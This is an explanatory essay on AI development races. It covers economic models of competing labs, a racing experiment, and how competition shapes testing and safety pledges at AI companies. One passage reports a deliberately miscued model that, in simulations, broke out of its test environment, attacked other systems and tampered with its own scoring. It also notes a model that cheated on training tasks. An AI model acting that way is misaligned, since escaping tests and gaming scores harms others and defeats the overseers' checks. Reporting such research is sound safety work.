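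Competition can also make companies release products too slowly. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can each release an AI now or test it privately and decide later. The firm that releases first gains a larger share of the market, but its release also shows its rival whether the technology is safe. If private tests are poor and the two technologies are very similar, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk. If private tests are good and the advantage of being first is large, both may release too early.

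The model is useful because it shows that competition does not always lead to haste. It applies less well to the most serious dangers, because it assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent any further harm. It also concerns only when a product is released, and a company can delay release while continuing to develop stronger models internally.

### Capability, safety knowledge and hazard

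Unlike the models above, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November paper by the economist Li Gan (2026), gives a result in months. Gan follows three AI companies, or labs, through a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The variable F measures capability, from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at the end.

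Each lab has an amount of computing power K, which doubles every six months. It gives a share x to research on stronger models and a share s to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Capability grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here φ(F) is the productivity of research with models of capability F. It rises tenfold over the takeoff period because better models help build their successors. Gan sets ε at one half, so a lab needs four times the computing power to double its pace.

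Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S:

dS/dt = σ × y(s)

where σ is the amount a lab learns in a month when it gives 5% of its computing power to safety, and y(s) adjusts that amount for other shares. The hazard λ is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S)

In the brackets, h(F) is the danger of having a model of a given capability, and k(F) × dF/dt is the danger of moving quickly to stronger models whose properties nobody knows. Safety knowledge reduces both. In Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Adding up λ over the whole period gives a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H).

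A lab that slows down therefore reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety, but it is also exposed to the dangers of each level for longer. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and neither competing nor cooperating labs would slow down. So the case for delay depends on how much labs learn from safety research (σ), which nobody has measured.

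### Why halving research buys only four months

A lab that halves its research doesn't take twice as long. Gan derives the length T of the takeoff period from the share x. With the paper's values, the formula is

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50%/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At a research share of 50%, the square root is 1 and T is 18 months. At 25%, the square root is 1.414 and the last bracket is 1.828, so the right-hand side is 1 + 2.586 = 3.586. Solving for T gives 22.1 months, so halving their research gains the labs about four months.

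If a lab cuts the share of its computing power that goes to research, growth in the number of chips makes up for much of the cut, because a lab that goes slowly now will have far more computing power when it reaches the later stages. To stretch the takeoff period to 69 months, the labs would have to reduce research to 0.06% of their computing power, which is close to stopping it.

### The prize and the shared hazard

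Gan's labs hurry for two reasons. One is a contest for a commercial prize, which makes up half of the industry's total value at the end of the takeoff period. A lab n that arrives at time Tₙ wins the prize with probability

pₙ = exp(−κTₙ) / Σ exp(−κTₘ)

where the sum covers all labs and κ measures how much a head start matters. Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals then wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. The rivals can still catch up, so this is far from a winner-take-all race.

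The other reason is that when one lab speeds up, it considers only the danger to its own business, even though a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

Consider a lab that could arrive one month earlier. It gains 0.25% from receiving its payoff sooner and about 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize, or 2.75% in total. Because it counts only a third of the loss it might cause, it would prefer to wait only if one more month of delay lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 2.75 = 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%. (A reduction of 1% here means that H falls by 0.01.) For N labs, a monthly discount rate r and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, this threshold is

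Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Now suppose the three labs choose one speed together to maximise their joint profit. One of them wins the prize whatever the speed, so going faster doesn't raise their joint chance of winning it. They also count the whole loss. They would accept another month of delay if it lowered the hazard by 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower than a racing lab's.

Gan's common rule is the one that three companies would choose out of self-interest alone if they could bind each other to it. It leaves out losses to the public, which might justify going even slower, and benefits to customers, which might justify going faster.

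### The calibrated results

| Situation | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no advantage in arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75% in the top row are assumptions that Gan took from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, dated August 2026. The project gives the numbers only "for the sake of example" and says it is "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan also took the number of labs from the proposals, along with an estimate that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk to 40%, which determines σ. The 50% research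 share is another input, because Gan chose κ so that the racing labs would settle on it.

The model calculates the bottom three rows from these inputs. If competing labs would get through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe, then according to the model, the same labs under a common rule would take almost four times as long and face a risk of about 6%.

The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact numbers, and it holds under quite a few changes to the model. When Gan refits the model to a longer racing takeoff of 36 months, the common rule still stretches it to 84 months and lowers the risk to about 4%. But the speed of the race depends heavily on κ, which measures how much a head start matters. With κ half as large, the labs put only 8% of their computing power into research, take 29.4 months and face a risk of 49%, while with κ twice as large, they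 race as fast as the model allows, take 14.6 months and face a risk of 81%. Choi and colleagues give reasons to expect an advantage from being early in AI, including data from users, the cost of switching providers, and better internal models for building the next one, but these reasons don't establish the value of κ.

Gan attributes most of the haste to the contest and the rest to labs ignoring some of the danger they cause, though the exact split depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the labs first start counting all the danger they cause, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates needs three times as large a benefit from waiting, including when the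 prize tempts it to hurry.

The model also fails to fit if the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes 50% the share that racing labs would choose. A short takeoff packs the same total danger into fewer months, so each month becomes more dangerous and hurrying through starts to look safer. The model therefore can't reproduce the assumed behaviour in a scenario that many people who worry about recursive self-improvement take seriously. This doesn't mean that short takeoffs remove the race, because if Gan keeps κ at 0.075 instead of fitting it again, the labs race at the maximum speed.

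The fit also fails when the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the uncounted danger are then enough to push labs beyond 50% research without any contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 5 to 10%, below that limit. The comparison is inexact because only the 11.8% figure is for a takeoff at full speed. Even so, if the danger is that small, this paper does not show that the contest is the main problem.

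In a lower-risk case, where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%. The racing labs' threshold for delay is then about 7 times the common rule's, instead of 33 times. The contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average, so the danger that each lab ignores becomes the larger cause.

The 69-month figure also depends on a simplification in Gan's model, in which each lab chooses a single research share and keeps it throughout. But in an 18-month takeoff, the labs reach the halfway point in capability after about 15 months, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. The AI Futures Project argues that fixed limits on research computing power add most of their extra time early, when it is least useful. A rule that allowed normal speed at first and slowed the labs sharply near the end might reduce risk by a similar amount with a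 shorter delay, but Gan's model can't be used to test this.

The legislature in the earlier example needed 15 months to bring a rule into force. If it began on the first day of Gan's racing takeoff, its rule would take effect just as the most dangerous three months began. If it recognised the problem a few months late, the rule would not take effect before the takeoff ended. Under the common rule, the legislature could take more than four years and still finish before the end of the takeoff.

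### The number of competitors

Gan finds, as the two earlier models mostly do, that more competitors make the race more dangerous:

| Number of labs | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Each additional lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and shrinks the share of the danger that each lab takes into account. In these figures, an additional lab adds no danger of its own, because Gan divides a fixed total among the labs. If each lab instead brings its own danger, labs may slow down somewhat as others enter, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

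Three models with different structures lead to much the same conclusion, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on one set of equations. But all three assume a large reward for getting ahead and a trade-off between speed and safety. They would all be wrong if customers switched freely to whichever AI system was best that month, or if safer systems also sold best.

### What one lab can achieve alone

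A company that worries about the race could slow down on its own. In Gan's model, if one of three labs cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement from applying the same limit to all three. A milder cut by one lab achieves only a slightly larger share of what the same cut by all three would. If one lab goes down to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

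The rivals slow down here because the restrained lab is no longer a serious threat to win, which makes the remaining race less intense. With a smaller prize, they might speed up instead. In Gan's main case, the prize is exactly at the boundary between these two responses, so rivals would not react to a very small act of restraint.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such commitments. In their model, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too, possibly leaving everyone better off. In both papers, rivals can respond well to a commitment, but Gan's figures suggest that most of the danger would remain. Gan's model also has labs choose their speed only once, so it leaves out companies that watch each other and reward or punish what they see.

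### Sharing every finding

Gan finds one alternative to a common rule that would slow the labs to the same pace, which is for every lab to publish all of its findings about capabilities at once. No lab could then get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also bring the same new capabilities and dangers to everyone. A lab that supplied a third of the shared research would be responsible for a third of both the progress and the danger, and would weigh them against each other just as the group would. The labs would settle at an average research share of 0.06%.

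Gan calls this "open source", but it is different from publishing an open-weight model, which lets people run a finished product without showing them how to build the next one. It also differs from the information that made teams reckless in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams learned how far ahead their rivals were but didn't receive their rivals' abilities.

Real publication falls short of the ideal. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes. Labs can also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up that part. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, which Gan's model leaves out. Labs in the model pay nothing extra to contribute to the shared research, while real companies raise billions of dollars partly by promising to know things that others don't.

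The mechanism may be more useful on a smaller scale. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies spend perhaps 25% of their computing power on safety research and publish the results. If a company used this share for capability research instead, it would supply all the computing power and its competitors would benefit from the published results. Regulators would then not have to decide which research counts as safety research, which is often hard.

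### Gan's verdict on the White House Accord

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies committed to safety controls and audits. The Accord doesn't limit research, so each lab still gains as much from arriving early, and the model gives the same 50% research share and 18 months. Gan argues that turning the commitments into law wouldn't change this, because each lab could still choose its speed.

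The audits could still reduce the risk by making labs do more for safety. Gan tests this by raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, an increase the Accord does not require. Because the danger is lower, the labs race harder and put all their remaining computing power into research. The risk falls from 75% to 53.6%, while a common rule with the same safety share would reduce it to 4.1%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs would cancel 26% to 34% of the improvement by going faster.

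The fall from 75% to 53.6% is hardly a failure, though, since it is slightly larger than the fall one lab achieves by almost stopping its research. The Accord leaves speed unchanged partly because auditors in the model can affect only how much safety work the labs do and how well it goes. Gan acknowledges that the model doesn't measure the monitoring itself. A real auditor might find a problem and persuade a board to delay a training run or a release. Whether the Accord slows anyone down depends on how often that happens, and on whether a company that waits can expect its rivals to face the same delay.

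## When rivals slow down without being forced

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard when both sides want it.

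In two models of the problem, firms watch each other and react, unlike the labs in Gan's calibrated race. A firm can therefore make its own restraint depend on its rival's, without any law or contract.

### When slowing down together pays

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) presents the more optimistic of the two models. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

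A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival's capability does. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Suppose both firms start exactly on the threshold, earning a profit of 1 a year, and discount future profits at rate r. If they pace, meaning that they develop at speed g along with the threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they run no risk. The present value of those profits is

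P = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

If they both race, profits grow at the full rate α − β, but a disaster may end them at any moment. With a constant hazard λ above the threshold, the value is

R = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger. The discount rate r appears in both and cancels, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left-hand side is the danger the firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up. If the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, the same condition holds with the hazard replaced by what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

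If g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04 a year, profits grow by about 4% a year in a race and 2% under pacing. Firms then prefer pacing once the hazard reaches 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 a year, or roughly a 2% chance of disaster each year. That threshold is high from the public's point of view, because a ten-year race at that hazard has an 18% chance of ending in disaster. Firms only start to prefer pacing at that point because they count nothing but their own profits.

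### Two outcomes that sustain themselves

The condition determines which outcome the firms would choose if they could decide together. But each firm controls only its own speed, and what it gains by slowing down depends on what its rival does next.

Say α is 0.10, β is 0.06, r is 0.08 and the hazard is 0.03 (invented numbers that fit the example). Joint pacing is worth 16.7 times current yearly profit and joint racing 14.3 times, so both firms prefer pacing. But suppose one firm is slightly ahead and believes its rival will race whatever happens. If it slows to the threshold's speed, it avoids a hazard of 3% a year but gives up (1 − g)α, or 5% a year, in profit growth. Its rival won't slow down in return, so it races. A firm that is behind has even less reason to slow down, since the leader determines the danger.

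If each firm instead expects the other to pace until one of them races, and to race forever after that, then racing loses money and both firms pace. Either expectation is self-fulfilling if both firms hold it.

Fudenberg and Koh find three regions, separated by the two cutoffs in this example:

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can sustain itself |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 2% a year | Racing |
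| Between the two cutoffs | 2% to 5% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 5% a year | Pacing |

In the lowest hazard region, a firm that races can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does, so it won't settle for the lower value of pacing. In the highest region, the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, because avoiding the danger is worth more to it than its lead. The middle region is worrying because racing can persist there at hazards up to 0.05, at which a ten-year race has a 39% chance of ending in disaster.

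The incentive to keep racing can be small. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn if it never slowed down.

Firms can also leave restraint too late. Once they have raced past the threshold, they can become safe only by pausing until it catches up, and while they wait, their profits don't grow and the danger continues. With the numbers above, the paper's formulas imply that a joint pause is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about 3.4 years. Since the threshold rises at half the racing speed, each year of racing takes a year of pausing to undo, so voluntary restraint stays in the firms' interest for only about 3.4 years after they cross the threshold. After that they would rather keep racing, even if each could be certain that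 the other would pause. Competition can therefore close the decision window without any change in the technology's danger or in how fast governments work.

Faster safety progress helps because firms that pace give up less growth. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing disappears as g approaches 1 if the danger jumps to a fixed level at the threshold, but not necessarily if the danger builds up gradually. When safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing firms move above the threshold very slowly and face little danger for a long time, so the benefit and risk of racing shrink together. In the example, racing can sustain itself at any g below 1 if each year's worth of capability above the threshold adds less than 0.4 percentage points to the yearly hazard.

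All of this assumes that both firms know where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross. Nobody knows either for frontier AI. In this example, a firm convinced that the hazard is 1% a year would race even if its rival put it at 4% and was eager to slow down, so disagreement about the size of the risk could prevent cooperation as effectively as greed. The model also treats safety progress as happening on its own, whereas in Gan's model it depends on how much computing power the labs give it.

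### What hidden models do to restraint

So far, the firms have seen each other's capabilities immediately. To allow for unreleased models, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a model and deploying it. Only deployed models earn profits, create danger and become visible to the rival.

A firm that secretly develops at full speed while its rival keeps to a slower pace gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival finds out, where L is the detection lag and g is the slower pace as a fraction of full speed. With a lag of six months and g = 0.5, the lead is three months of full-speed development. A longer lag produces a larger lead, which makes a breach more valuable. The rival can respond by racing too, but it never closes the gap because neither firm can exceed full speed.

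In the middle region, pacing therefore survives only up to some maximum lag. For the invented numbers used above, the paper's formula gives:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | None |
| 2.1% | 7 months |
| 2.5% | 2.9 years |
| 3% | 6.3 years |
| 5% or more | Any |

A lag of a few months matters here only when the firms barely prefer pacing to begin with. But these are the rates of a slow-growing industry. If every rate were ten times as high, with profits growing by 40% a year in a race, the hazards in the table would be ten times as high and the lags a tenth as long. At a hazard of 25% a year, pacing would then continue only if the lag were no longer than about three and a half months, and a company can easily keep a model to itself for that long.

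Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with long-term access like an employee's. Disclosure doesn't guarantee restraint, because joint racing can still sustain itself in this version, whatever the lag. Assuming that undeployed models are harmless probably understates the problem, since a company can do dangerous things with a model it never sells.

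This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowing rivals' capabilities often made teams more reckless, but those teams chose a safety level once and could not react to each other. When firms can react, information about rivals lets them respond to a breach, and expecting that response deters firms from committing one.

How long restraint lasts affects how much time a slow institution has to respond. In the earlier example, a dangerous capability was 12.6 months away at the faster pace, and a legislature needed 15 months to respond. If developers kept to half speed throughout, the capability would be 25.2 months away, and the legislature would have about ten months to spare. If they kept to half speed for only six months and then returned to the faster pace, the capability would arrive after 15.6 months, leaving a margin of less than three weeks. If they sped up in secret,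 the legislature wouldn't know it had less time.

### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin*, the more pessimistic companion paper from July 2026, models two firms that develop at full speed until they stop, and can never resume once they do. In the model, the danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm would stop there because the hazard is now as large as the growth in profit from going further. It also knows that its rival will see it stop and do the same.

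If news that one firm has stopped reaches its rival after a random delay, the firm that stops first loses ground, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. If the average delay is long enough, the firms may never stop, and disaster is then certain. In the paper's main numerical example (taking its unit of time as a year), stopping together at once is worth 10 times current yearly profit, while racing forever is worth about 1.2 times. The firms may still race forever if news takes more than 15 years on average, though it also remains possible that both stop. The example assumes an extreme hazard, with disaster arriving after one year on average, but it shows how large a shared gain firms can miss.

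When firms can detect a rival's stop sooner, the race always ends, though often late. Each firm would rather stop second, so both wait for the other to stop, which economists call a war of attrition. The wait is fairly short when detection is fast, because outlasting the rival earns a firm extra profit only until the rival's stop becomes known, while every month that both keep going leaves both worse off. Fudenberg and Koh show that how late the race is expected to end shrinks roughly in proportion to the average detection delay.

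Faster news can also do harm when the firms distrust each other. Suppose each thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. In the same example, both can stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they can't, because each firm now loses little by racing on until it has proof that the other has stopped. Below seven months, cooperation becomes possible again, since a firm that stops first can count on a willing rival to follow quickly. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse, even if a larger one would help. I would not read much into the exact figures, but the mechanism is plausible.

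The assumption that danger ends when development stops is doubtful for AI, because existing models remain in use and people can copy some of them. Fudenberg and Koh find that if a permanent background risk remains, firms respond to how fast the risk is growing and hardly at all to how high it already is, so a severe but steady risk wouldn't stop them. A higher background risk can prolong the race, because firms that expect to lose everything soon have little left to protect.

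### A race in the laboratory

These calculations assume perfectly rational firms. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

Each participant played a company in a race for "technological supremacy" against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit of money if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

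Only the winner, or both players after a tie, risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. A player's probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the treatment's maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

These rules reward a very small lead. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. A player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins outright. Even in the 90% treatment, that player runs only a 10% risk of a setback and has expected earnings of 99 units.

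Fernández Domingos and Han predicted, in a plan registered before the experiment, that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both treatments. A separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. Participants in the 10% treatment chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference. But the researchers added that treatment later, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment, so the groups differed in more than the risk they faced.

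The findings about rivalry come from analyses the researchers chose after seeing these results. The clearest finding is that the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing it to about 70%. For participants who had just chosen Safe themselves, the ratio was 1.8 in the most detailed version of this analysis. The ratio was only 1.3, and could be due to chance (p = 0.057), in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more inclined to Unsafe than others.

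The evidence that falling behind made people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. But after players had chosen Unsafe themselves, those further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again.

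If the copying is real, it fits the theory rather well. Two players who copy each other will keep making the choice they both started with, whether Safe or Unsafe, for the whole race. Copying can therefore sustain either outcome, much as the threat to race can also sustain pacing in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round did tend to choose it more often later, though this link also weakens in the fuller analyses.

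### From the game to companies and states

The experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a competitor. Showing that would have required a comparison group of people developing the same technology alone. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so the link between an opponent's move and a participant's next choice doesn't prove that one caused the other.

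A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risks, and only if that player won or tied. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, a disaster destroys both firms, so each has a reason to care about the other's safety. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people would hold back to prevent a shared catastrophe.

Players had about twenty minutes, could earn at most £5 in bonuses and could not talk to each other. An AI company has a board, investors, safety staff and lawyers, and it can negotiate with its rivals in public. Some of these differences could make restraint easier, while others, especially investors, could make it harder.

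Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race game to seven AI language models. The models followed no common strategy, and some that chose Unsafe about equally often reacted differently to their opponents and to their position in the race. Presenting the game in an equivalent form could change a model's choices. With three to five players, adding competitors didn't steadily increase risk-taking. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated payoffs, so their behaviour is poor evidence about human strategy. Still, these differences are a reason not to expect one race game to predict how very different organisations will act.

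Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government that cares mainly about being ahead of its rival has a β almost as large as α. The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), then falls towards zero, so both governments would prefer joint pacing even if the danger were small. But the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, doesn't move, and a government that expects its rival to race still has the same reason to race. Such rivals have the most to gain from an agreement, over the widest range of risks, but without one they can both keep racing.

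## How competition affects safety decisions inside AI companies

In the racing models, firms choose how fast to move, but people in real AI companies mostly make smaller decisions, such as whether to redo some training after a warning sign, how long to test a finished AI system, and whether to let outsiders try it before launch. A rival's progress can influence each of these decisions even if nobody decides to race. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies themselves, which have sometimes hurried and sometimes held back.

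### From the end of training to the release date

Some safety checks take place before training ends. One is vetting the tasks used in reinforcement learning, since a badly built task can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to rule on each one the systems flagged. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. The company doesn't blame competition for the backlog, though one would expect such a backlog at a company in a hurry.

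Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks to see what effect they could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. Several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same cybersecurity simulations. A company that takes shortcuts during training can therefore leave itself more problems to find in later testing.

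Employees then start using the model inside the company. Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, added a 24-hour review before staff could use the model widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, during monitored internal use. It is hard to test long tasks on a live network in a one-day review.

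Outside tests take longer. METR estimates that a single time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Its staff arrange access to the model and use a small set of practice tasks to find the software setup that suits it. They then start about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day, but equipment breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several people have to read the suspicious runs to check whether the model cheated. The estimate covers only one kind of test and doesn't include time for the developer to act on the result.

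When a rival launches a model, the safety work it is most likely to shorten is the last step, fixing the problems that tests found. Suppose a company plans to launch a model six weeks after training ends. An outside group needs one week to arrange access and two weeks to test, and the company needs two more weeks to fix whatever the group finds, which leaves a week to spare. If a rival launches and the company moves its own launch forward by two weeks, it can still run the whole evaluation and truthfully announce that it did, but it has one week for fixes instead of two. (All these numbers except the length of the test are invented.)

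Frequent releases put a similar strain on evaluators. Anthropic released four models in just under seven weeks: Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. At one to two weeks per model, METR would need four to eight weeks to test them one after another, and they come from only one developer. METR can run some of this work in parallel, but it describes its capacity as limited, and its May 2026 list had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

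Access also depends on the company's goodwill, because a developer can drop an outside test without breaking any rule. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic, for the first time, left the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, out of its pre-release tests. The article does not link this to rivalry, and the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release a week earlier.

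In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi makes the more basic complaint that the major companies already test their models before release, with third parties taking part, but nothing guarantees that a bad result will change what the company does.

### Late warnings and shorter reviews

One of the few reported cases of a safety warning conflicting with a competitive schedule comes from Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) reports that in mid-February 2025, Dario Amodei received a Slack message about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was days from release. Senior members of the safety team feared that, without the right safeguards, people could use the model to help create biological weapons. At the time, Anthropic was working quickly to keep up with its competitors.

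The remaining days would hardly have been enough for a METR-style evaluation. But the warning did reach the company's leaders before the launch, and pressure to hurry does not prove that anyone cut a test short. Anthropic has since written that the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also tended to cheat on its training tasks, and that the company did not detect this until late in training.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In April 2025, OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the revised version relies more on automated tests to speed up product development, although OpenAI said it had not abandoned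 human testing.

METR spends much of its week or two restarting failed runs and repairing tasks, and a company could automate those steps to shorten its reviews without reducing safety. Reading suspicious runs is harder to automate safely, because METR still has people review the runs that its automated cheating checks flag. Whether OpenAI's faster reviews were weaker depends on which of these steps it sped up. Outsiders would also need to know how long each review was supposed to take to work out how many weeks competition has removed.

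### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also states that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

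A reasonable argument for such a clause is that a company protects few people by locking up a dangerous model if criminals can already get a similar one from another company. This argument works for misuse, because an attacker will pick the least guarded model. It is much weaker for loss of control, because each poorly controlled system can cause harm whatever other systems exist.

The conditions also tie a company's minimum safeguards to those of its rivals. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10 and a rival launched a high-risk model at 4, a company at 10 could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that the overall risk had barely changed, since the worse model was already out. If every developer had the same clause, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

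Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was among the changes that drew criticism, and cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats from advanced AI. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment", partly because of how it handles the level of assurance. It also noted that OpenAI had not worked out what to do about a model in the framework's most dangerous category, "Critical".

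That gap became a practical problem sixteen months later, on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI decided that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI slowed the model down, tightened its controls and began rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So in the hardest case so far, OpenAI went beyond its written framework, and the clause that would have let it loosen its safeguards had no visible effect on its decision.

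Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it dropped this commitment in a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company's stated reason concerned what happens when one developer pauses to put safety measures in place and the others don't.

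Tegmark replied that the companies had helped create the race they now used as an excuse. He told Axios, in remarks reproduced in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Even if he is right about the history, Anthropic could still be right about the effect of stopping alone. In Gan's model, one lab that nearly stops its research achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. Tegmark's point is stronger as an argument about what companies should lobby for.

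Anthropic later made a new pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival will never slow down. Conditional promises can sustain restraint, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but each firm in that model can see what the other is doing and needs only one other firm to cooperate.

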